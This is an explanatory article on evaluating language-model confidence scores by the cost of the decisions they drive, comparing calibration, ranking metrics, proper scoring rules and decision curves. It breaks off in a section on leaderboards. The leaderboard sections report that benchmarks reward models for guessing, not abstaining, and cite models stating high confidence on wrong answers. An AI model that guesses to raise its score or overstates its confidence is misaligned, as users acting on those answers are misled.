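# Judging uncertainty scores by the cost of the decisions they drive

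## Uncertainty scores, decisions and costs

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write equally fluent text when they are right and when they are wrong. Developers and researchers therefore often pair an answer with an uncertainty score, a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. A score that gives the probability that the answer is correct is called confidence. The recipient can then act on the answer, set it aside (abstention) or pass the question to a person or another model (deferral).

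These choices have costs, and the costs are rarely equal. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) considers software that sends employees' support requests to queues. A request sent to the right queue saves a person from sorting it by hand. A request sent to the wrong queue still needs that person, but later and after some wasted work. An uncertainty score is useful here if it leads to better choices given those costs. Most published comparisons instead use one metric for the answers and another for the scores. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECUAS$_n$* that this practice misses a system's value to its user.

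Developers can get uncertainty scores in several ways. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability, so the average probability over the answer can serve as a score. A developer can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is and use the number it returns, called its stated confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these, along with scores from a model's internal activations and from hedging words such as "probably". None of these scores is necessarily the probability that the answer is correct. Token probabilities depend on the wording as well as on the facts, and the model generates a stated 85% as text, like the rest of its answer. So it helps to distinguish p,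 the true probability that the answer is correct, from s, the confidence that the user sees.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Someone who gives an answer earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, which comes on average to

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more. Multiplying out the bracket gives p − L + pL ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

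p ≥ L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. With no penalty (L = 0), t is 0 and even a wild guess loses nothing. The threshold rises to 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9.

L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured relative to abstaining. Real costs seldom come in that form but are easy to convert. Gupta's illustrative costs are 0 for a correct route, 1 for a person's time and 5 for a wrong route. Compared with handing the ticket to a person, a correct route saves 1 and a wrong one adds 4, so L is 4 and t is 4/5, or 0.8.

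The rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, using the same threshold, that once we know p exceeds 0.8, it makes no difference whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. But the rule applies to p, and the user has only s. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that a single threshold on estimated probabilities may not be optimal when the estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. On remote-sensing images of English farmland, this gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rates, but they set the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

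The same problem can arise with language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average, and that how far their confidence exceeded their accuracy varied across question sets. Logical reasoning was among the sets on which they were overconfident. A cut-off on s that suits one kind of question can therefore be too lenient for another.

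### One game on several scales

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer a version of this scoring scheme that gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than t.

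This is equivalent to the penalty game. Subtracting t from all three payoffs gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, the version in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Dividing those by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), where t/(1 − t) is L. Neither step changes which option is better, because each one shifts or scales all the payoffs equally.

The oldest version of the decision rule is stated in costs. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s, published the standard treatment in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore at least as good as rejecting when 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently when p is at least 1 − c. The confidence threshold t is thus 1 − c, which gives c = 1 − t. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) derives the same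 identity from the penalty game. Measured as a shortfall from a perfect score, an abstention costs 1 and an error costs 1 + L. Dividing both by 1 + L makes an error cost 1 and an abstention 1 − t.

| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Average advantage of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −L | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | p − t |
| Credit version shifted by t | 1 − t | 0 | −t | p − t |
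| Chow's costs (lower is better) | 0 | 1 − t | 1 | p − t |

Every row leads to the same decisions, but the scores differ in size. At t = 0.9, a correct answer beats an abstention by one point on the penalty scale and by a tenth of a point on the credit scale, so the same gap between two systems looks ten times smaller on the credit scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) expresses the gain over always abstaining, on the credit scale, as coverage (the share of questions answered) times the difference between accuracy on those questions and t. A system that answers half the questions at 85% accuracy gains 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.05 when t is 0.75, and loses when t is 0.9.

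*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the article by Kalai and colleagues, mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 at t = 0.75. The correct value is 3, which follows from the preprint's formula, t/(1 − t), and appears in the published article.

### Calibration and ranking

All of this requires a value for L, but researchers who compare scoring methods usually have no particular user in mind. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts the metrics in use into seven families and notes that every metric in the decision family depends on a threshold. The common metrics ECE, AUROC and AURC don't need one, which is surely a large part of why researchers use them.

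Confidence scores are calibrated when they match observed frequency, so that 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from being calibrated. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

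A low ECE gives the user some protection. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a known bound for decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If a user treats the confidence as a true probability, then replacing every instance of one action with another in hindsight would improve the average payoff by at most twice the ECE. If the ECE is computed from rounded scores, the bound requires the user to act on the rounded scores too. In the penalty game, payoffs run from −L to 1, so the bound becomes 2(1 + L) times the ECE. At L = 9, an ECE of 0.05 allows an average loss of up to one point per question, which is as much as a correct answer earns.

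So the protection is weak when errors carry a large loss. ECE also doesn't measure whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but at L = 3 its user abstains on every question and gains nothing.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged. It therefore gives no information about where to set the cut-off or what happens to a user who sets it at t.

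Scores can be well calibrated and still fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. In Gupta's experiment, GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its prompt, gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and got 45.9% of them right. Gupta then recalibrated the scores, using labelled examples to map them to probabilities. The method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two scores. It turned every 1.000 into 0.480, which removed nearly all the calibration error but left AUROC at 0.500. At a threshold of 0.8, the new scores send every ticket to a person, which is safer than before but doesn't reduce the sorting people have to do. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on a multiple-choice benchmark and also found that good calibration did not necessarily go with good ranking.

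AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, uses the same ordering but also takes accuracy into account. The evaluator accepts the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on, notes the error rate among the accepted answers at each step, and averages these rates. Lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this average as the expected error rate when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. Few users choose coverage that way; a user with a known L wants to stop accepting answers where p drops below t, and AURC does not measure how the system performs at that point. A more accurate model also tends to get a better AURC even if it ranks its answers no better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that subtracting the best achievable AURC,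 a popular correction, does not fully remove this effect.

Researchers disagree about whether a metric should ignore the numerical values of the scores and evaluate only their order. Estienne and colleagues call it a major flaw that AURC does not penalize overestimated or underestimated uncertainties as long as the order stays the same. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that a score can rank answers almost perfectly and still be numerically wrong, but uses AURC as its main metric because it evaluates the order. In support of this second position, Franc and colleagues proved that a score that orders cases correctly by risk is enough for optimal decisions, provided that the cut-off is set correctly.

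### Ten answers

That proviso matters a lot. For example, a model might answer ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly, for a user with L = 3, so that t = 0.75.

Method A gives a score of 0.98 to every correct answer and 0.93 to every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.0, the highest possible. But all ten scores are above the 0.75 threshold for answering, so a user who treats them as probabilities of being correct answers all ten questions and ends with 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 points, compared with 0 for abstaining on all of them.

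Method B assigns 0.85 to three of the correct answers, 0.65 to the four wrong ones and 0.35 to the remaining three correct ones. There are 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and B scores the correct answer higher in 12 of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its user gives only the three answers scored 0.85 and earns +3.

With ten equal-width groups, ECE is 0.36 for A and 0.50 for B. AURC is about 0.11 for A and 0.31 for B. A therefore scores better than B on all three metrics, even though its user ends up nine points worse off.

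The user could have earned far more with A's scores. Recalibrating on labelled examples would move the scores of 0.98 towards 1, because those answers are right, and the scores of 0.93 towards 0, because those answers are wrong. The user would then give six answers and earn +6. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 without recalibrating would have the same result. Neither change can help with B at this penalty. If the user accepts B's answers in order of confidence, the running total peaks at 3 after the third answer, because the next four are wrong. The ranking of the answers determines the most that a user can earn with a cut-off, here 6 for A and 3 for B. The level of the scores and the choice of cut-off determine how much of that the user actually earns, which was none with A.

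The comparison also depends on the penalty, as the totals for other values of L show:

| L | t | A, scores as stated | A, recalibrated | B, scores as stated | B, best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −30 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

At L = 1 the ranking of the two methods reverses. A's user earns 2 points, while B's user also gives the four wrong answers scored at 0.65 and loses 1 point. A single number that doesn't fix L must combine results from different values of L. Proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, average them.

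Method A slightly exaggerates a common pattern. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that six of seven small models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials. Larger models can also be this confident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. In the audit's clean condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct.

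At L = 3, that gap does no harm on average across the band, since the 82.9% accuracy is above the threshold and each answer still earns about 0.3 points. At L = 9, each answer loses about 0.7 points on average, and the user cannot tell this from the stated confidence. At the same penalty, Anthropic's Fable 5, with 94.8% accuracy at an average confidence of 94.5%, would earn nearly half a point per answer.

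Raising the cut-off, the easy fix for Method A, works only if there is some gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. Stated confidence is often too coarse to show one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%.

It also requires labelled answers that resemble future ones. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), which examined 19 scoring methods, reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset may miss its target on another because the questions have changed or because the method is sensitive to its cut-off. Moon found this problem in small open models. An external cut-off at t = 0.5 clearly beat a plain instruction to answer or abstain when the recalibration used labels from the same questions as the test. But when the recalibration and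 the test used different sets of trivia questions, the cut-off did worse than the plain instruction at t = 0.75.

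## Proper scoring rules as averages over many decisions

### One forecast for many users

A weather service publishes one probability of frost for people whose costs differ widely. Meteorologists describe each person's choice with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. A user can pay for protection, which costs the same whatever the weather, or go without it. Going without costs nothing if there is no frost and a larger loss if there is, so its average cost is that loss times the probability of frost. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss, a fraction called the user's cost-loss ratio.

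Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A 10% chance of bad weather therefore justifies protecting a raisin crop but not gritting the roads.

The cost-loss ratio corresponds to the threshold t. A user who protects needlessly wastes the cost of protection. A user who fails to protect before a frost suffers the loss but saves the cost of protection, so this mistake costs the difference. As fractions of the loss, the two mistakes cost t and 1 − t. The penalty game has the same structure, where answering corresponds to protecting. A wrong answer scores L points less than abstaining, and abstaining when the answer is correct forgoes 1 point. Dividing these two amounts by 1 + L again gives t and 1 − t.

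No single yes-or-no forecast suits everyone, because users have different thresholds for acting. Richardson measures a forecast's value as the saving it brings over knowing only how often the event usually happens, divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. With one set of yes-or-no rain forecasts, issued five days ahead, users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving from a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts from the same weather centre helped a much wider range of users, since each could apply their own threshold.

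### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves for this purpose in 2006, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain them with biopsies for prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. At those odds, nine unnecessary biopsies weigh as much as one cancer found. Net benefit counts the cancers found (true positives), subtracts the unnecessary biopsies (false positives) at this exchange rate, and divides by the number of patients, N:

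net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / N.

Their hypothetical test finds 40% of dangerous cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. If 10 men in 100 have such a cancer, the test finds 4 and sends 9 other men for a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, 9 needless biopsies offset one cancer found, so the test's net benefit is 3 per 100 men. A biopsy for everyone finds all 10 cancers but leads to 90 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is 0. At a threshold of 2%, one cancer found is worth 49 needless biopsies, and the net benefit is about 8.2 for a biopsy for everyone and 3.8 for the test. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t for each test, along with lines for treating everyone and treating no one, so readers can look up the result at their own threshold.

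For a language model, a true positive is a correct answer that the user gives, and a false positive is a wrong one. Since t/(1 − t) equals L, the formula becomes

net benefit = (correct answers given − L × wrong answers given) / N,

which is the average score per question in the penalty game. The two reference lines become answering everything and always abstaining. The formula is much older than decision curves. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* credits it to Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a profit and false positives by a loss. Dividing Peirce's measure by the profit gives net benefit.

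The relevant thresholds differ, however. Vickers and colleagues draw their curve only up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable for anyone to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Someone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a correct one has a threshold above 50%.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A decision curve gives a result for every t, but people who compare many methods usually want one number. The Brier score is among the oldest single-number scores. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to stop forecasters from "hedging", or reporting something other than what they believed to get a better score.

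For one answer with confidence s, the Brier score is (1 − s)² if the answer is correct and s² if it is wrong. The evaluator averages these values over all answers, and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score.) If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = s² − 2ps + p = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

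The last term doesn't depend on s, and (s − p)² is zero only when s equals p. A forecaster who believes p therefore does best by reporting p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper because no other report does equally well. Hoessly (2026) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a report off by ε raises the expected score by ε² whether it is too high or too low, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01.

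Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose an evaluator used the plain distance instead of its square, so that a correct answer scored 1 − s and a wrong one scored s. If p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. Lower scores are better, so this score would reward overconfidence.

Log loss is the other common proper scoring rule. It equals −log s for a correct answer and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value with respect to s is (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at s = p.

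### From one threshold to all of them

Savage, Schervish, and Buja and colleagues developed the result that, under mild conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of the losses that users with different decision thresholds incur.

To see how this works, imagine many users who receive the same answer with the same confidence s. Each gives the answer if s is above their own t. If the answer is wrong, every user with a threshold below s has given it and pays t. If it is correct, every user with a threshold above s has withheld it and pays 1 − t. Writing w(t) for the weight on users with threshold t, the total cost is

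∫₀ˢ t w(t) dt for a wrong answer, and

∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt for a correct one.

With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are s² and (1 − s)², which give the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the expressions inside the integrals simplify to 1/(1 − t) and 1/t, and the integrals are −log(1 − s) and −log s, which give log loss. The third weight is a spike of size 2 at t = 0.5 and zero elsewhere. The loss is then 1 for each wrong answer with confidence above one half and each correct answer with confidence below it. The average loss is the error rate of someone who accepts answers with confidence above one half and rejects the rest. If every confidence is above one half, this equals the model's error rate. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) list these three weights in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* and credit them to Buja and colleagues.

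The same construction shows why a dishonest report increases the average loss. For a user with threshold t, the expected loss is (1 − p)t from giving the answer and p(1 − t) from withholding it, a difference of t − p. If the report is s instead of p, only users with thresholds between s and p make the wrong choice, and each one's expected loss rises by the distance from t to p. Suppose p is 0.8 and the stated confidence is 0.9. Users with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 then give an answer that they should withhold. With a weight of 2, their extra losses add up to 0.01, which is Hoessly's ε².

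### What the weights imply about users

The Brier score gives every value of t equal weight, which puts most of the weight on low values of the penalty L. Half falls on users with L below 1, who lose less from a wrong answer than they gain from a correct one. Another 40% falls on penalties from 1 to 9, 9% on penalties from 9 to 99, and only 1% on anything higher.

Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of L. Penalties from 1 to 10 carry as much total weight as penalties from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000, and so on without limit. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 therefore has an infinite log loss, since even users with enormous penalties would have given it. Taken at face value, the confidence of 1.000 on every ticket in Gupta's experiment gives a Brier score of 0.541 and an infinite log loss. Accuracy puts all its weight at L = 1.

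Schneider and colleagues call all three weights pathological. The spike requires both kinds of mistake to be equally harmful, and the constant weight carries no information about users. Log loss puts unlimited weight on extreme thresholds, where one kind of error does almost no harm and always making the same decision would be good enough. But Ferrer and Ramos (2025), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend log loss for high-stakes uses because the Brier score gives little weight to extreme thresholds and so can miss bad probabilities near 0 and 1.

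On answers from language models, Ferrer and Ramos seem to have the stronger argument. A user with L = 99 could abstain on everything, but a user who trusts the stated confidence won't abstain when it is 99.5%, and models often give such figures for wrong answers. A metric with little weight at high thresholds hardly reflects the harm from following these scores.

The two papers also name different scores as the one that weights users uniformly, but only because they scale the costs of mistakes differently. Schneider and colleagues name the Brier score, and Ferrer and Ramos name log loss. Ferrer and Ramos set the costs of the two mistakes at 1/(1 − t) and 1/t, which are the costs t and 1 − t divided by t(1 − t). On their scale, the weight for log loss is constant and the weight for the Brier score is proportional to t(1 − t). Changing the scale doesn't change either score, so uniform weighting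 is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

### Two scores for the same hundred answers

The choice of weights can determine which of two methods scores better. Suppose there are 100 answers in two groups of 50. Every answer in the first group is correct, and 80% of those in the second group are. Method X gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.9. Method Y gives 0.95 to the first group and 0.5 to the second.

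| Metric | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.175 | X |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.126 | X |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.372 | X |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | Y |

X is perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 100 answers are correct. Y's scores are too low by 0.05 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second, but they separate the groups. All ten wrong answers are in the second group, along with 40 correct ones. Of the 900 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, Y ranks the correct answer higher in 500 and ties in the other 400, which gives an AUROC of 700/900.

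A user of X gives every answer as long as t is below 0.9, and earns 90 − 10L points. A user of Y gives only the first group of answers when t is between 0.5 and 0.95, and earns 50 points. The two totals are equal when 90 − 10L = 50, which gives L = 4 and t = 0.8.

| L | t | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 30 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 50 |
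| 12 | 0.92 | 0 | 50 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

X is better for users with a penalty L between 1 and 4, and Y is better for those with L between 4 and 19. Outside that range the two methods do equally well. X has the better Brier score because of how the score weights these groups. The first group adds 0.045 to X's advantage and the second subtracts about 0.009, which leaves the difference of 0.036 between the two Brier scores. With log loss the corresponding amounts are about 0.096 and 0.049, so X still scores better, but Y's advantage in the second group offsets half of X's advantage in the first instead of a fifth.

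### Calibration as a diagnosis

X always states the base rate, which here is the model's overall accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos base their case against calibration metrics on this kind of forecaster, and they argue that comparisons between systems should use the average of a proper score instead of ECE. Brier similarly warned in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

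Researchers often report ECE together with accuracy or AUROC to cover both calibration and discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos object that this doesn't show which system is better overall when one is better calibrated and the other is more accurate. A proper score combines both aspects in one number. They also suggest dividing it by the score of a forecaster that always predicts the base rates, so that a value above 1 means the system's probabilities, as they stand, are worse than the base rates alone.

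Ferrer and Ramos keep a role for calibration during development. A developer can recalibrate a system, preferably on data outside the test set, and see how much the proper score improves. They call this improvement the calibration loss. X's calibration loss is zero. Recalibrating Y with enough labelled examples would change its scores of 0.95 to 1 and its scores of 0.5 to 0.8, lowering its Brier score from 0.126 to 0.080, below X's 0.090. The recalibrated Y also earns at least as much as X at every penalty, so Y is the better choice for everyone if someone can recalibrate it. Without recalibration, X is the better choice on the Brier score.

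Their experiments with image classifiers include a case where the worse-calibrated network gave better probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a recalibrated ResNet-20 network had an ECE of 0.8%, while a RepVGG-a2 network without recalibration had an ECE of 3.2%. But RepVGG-a2 had the lower log loss (0.092 against 0.101, after division by the base-rate score) and misclassified about 4.8% of pictures, against 7.5% for ResNet-20.

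The advantage nearly disappeared for users who could abstain. When abstaining cost a tenth as much as an error (t = 0.9), the average cost was 0.309 for RepVGG-a2 and 0.311 for ResNet-20, on a scale where rejecting every picture costs 1. Recalibration reduced the cost for RepVGG-a2 to 0.239. On a harder set with 100 categories, the network VGG19 had a cost of 1.583 before recalibration, so its users would have done better to reject every picture. Recalibration reduced this to 0.804 and barely changed the error rate. These results support using proper scores to compare systems, but they also show that poor calibration can greatly increase the cost at a high threshold.

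### When the answers differ too

X and Y attach different scores to the same answers, but two language models usually give different answers, so comparing the Brier scores of their confidence can be misleading. A model that gets every question wrong and states a confidence of 0.1 each time has a Brier score of 0.01. A model that gets 90% right and always states 0.9 has a score of 0.09, which looks worse. But the first model's users earn nothing at any threshold above 0.1, while the second's earn 90 − 10L points per hundred questions as long as L is below 9.

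The Brier score measures the cost of bad decisions about the answers a model has given. Rejecting a wrong answer is the best possible decision, so it has zero cost, even though a better model would have given a correct answer. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population, because even perfect forecasts score differently when the underlying risks differ. A perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 if every true probability is 0.5, and 0 if every true probability is 0 or 1. Two models that answer the same questions differently have, in effect, different populations of answers.

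Net benefit avoids this problem because it counts the correct answers that users receive. The metric from Estienne and colleagues instead penalizes every wrong answer that users accept and every rejection, even of a wrong answer, then averages over different penalties for rejection. When those rejection penalties have equal weight and the number of possible answers is very large, the formula reduces to the Brier score plus the error rate. The model that is always wrong then scores 1.01 and the other model 0.19.

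### Does the average describe anyone?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, object that an average over all thresholds can favour a test that no sensible doctor would choose. One of their examples is cancer surgery in which 20% of patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, and missing the spread leads to a recurrence. A sensitive test detects 95% of patients with spread but also flags half of those without it. A specific test detects only half of patients with spread and flags 5% of those without it. If each test result counts as a probability of 0 or 1, the specific test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 for the sensitive test. But at a threshold of 5%, which suits a dangerous and easily treated condition, the sensitive test has the higher net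 benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Removing the nodes from every patient also does better than the specific test, with a net benefit of 0.158.

The two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, and above that the specific test is better. The Brier score puts four-fifths of its weight above 20%, where hardly any doctor treating this condition would set the threshold. So the example is evidence against the Brier score's weights, not against proper scoring rules in general. Assel and colleagues themselves note that net benefit at a fixed threshold is a proper score.

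The wrong weights can affect the design of a weather forecasting system. Meteorologists often report the Brier skill score, which is the improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the event's usual frequency, as a share of the largest possible improvement. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) credit Murphy with proving in 1966 that this score equals a forecast's overall value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly over the whole range. But the ratios Richardson collected are all 0.125 or lower. For forecasts of heavy rain, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, while the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

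Richardson also examined how many simulations a weather centre should run to estimate a probability. For events that are hard to predict, running more than 30 to 50 brought little gain as measured by the Brier skill score. An idealized calculation for a rare event, which gave more weight to users with low ratios, showed potential benefits from running several hundred. A centre guided by the Brier skill score alone could therefore run too few simulations for the users who need the forecasts most.

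The usual argument for averaging is that evaluators don't know the costs when they test a method. Estienne and colleagues point out that the cost of rejecting an answer can vary between applications, users and even questions, and that a system that does well at one cost may do badly at another. Choosing a single L would not solve this problem, because an evaluator would choose X at L = 3 but Y at L = 6.

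This defence applies only when the costs are unknown. Ferrer and Ramos agree that when an application has definite costs, developers should use those costs instead of log loss. For example, two of their recalibrated CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 and VGG19, had almost the same log loss (0.101 and 0.103 after division by the base-rate score), but VGG19 made fewer errors, while ResNet-20 had a slightly lower cost for users who could abstain.

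Often the user has partial knowledge of the costs, such as a plausible range. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit only over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50. Schneider and colleagues go further and put explicit weights on the costs they expect.

A range of thresholds helps most when one method leads throughout it. Y is at least as good as X between t = 0.8 and t = 0.95, so any weights within that range favour Y. Over a wider range, the result can depend on where the range starts. Averaged evenly over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, net benefit is about 0.53 per answer for X and 0.50 for Y. Starting at 0.6 instead reverses the order, because X's average falls to 0.46 while Y's stays at 0.50. Reporting only the average hides this, but a decision curve shows the lines for X and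 Y crossing at 0.8.

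## Leaderboards that subtract points for wrong answers

Most leaderboards, which publicly rank models by test score, give points for correct answers and treat a wrong answer the same as no answer. For a model that may decline to answer, this is the penalty game with L = 0, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making.

OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the example of asking a model for a person's birthday when it has no information about the date. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses would on average gain one point and give 364 wrong dates.

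In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when correct answers score 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score 0, whatever the model believes about the answer. Suppose that a question has a finite number of possible responses and at least one is correct. The probabilities that the various responses are correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a positive expected score, which is better than the 0 for abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

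The proof is about the best strategy, which a model might not follow. Kalai and colleagues worry that developers train and choose models to do well on these tests, and so end up with models that guess.

### Ten popular benchmarks

They read the grading rules of ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common this scoring is. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine several tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of software problems to fix, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

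Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But WildBench gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as the correct answer, but developers report results on the famous ones. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its test results, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, all among the nine that give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will have little effect while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

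### Two OpenAI models from 2025

OpenAI's announcement compares two of its small models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy alone. It answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

Per hundred questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L points and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The totals are equal when 2 = 49L, which makes both L and t about 0.04. The older model, o4-mini, is therefore better only for someone who would act on an answer with a 4% chance of being right, because its 51 extra answers added two correct answers and 49 wrong ones.

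Despite its advantage, the newer model's total falls below zero once the penalty L exceeds about 0.85, compared with 0.32 for o4-mini. At L = 1, the newer model's total is −4 and o4-mini's is −51, so a user with that penalty would do better to ignore both models on questions this hard.

OpenAI took these figures from its GPT-5 system card, the equivalent of Google's model card. Anyone with the correct and wrong shares can calculate a net score (points for correct answers minus points for wrong ones) for their own L, so the card didn't need to include one.

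### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that subtracts points for wrong answers. Its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), criticizes every major evaluation dataset for encouraging models to attempt every question. The company argues that a failed attempt can be useful in some work, such as writing new software features, but that a model should never make up facts.

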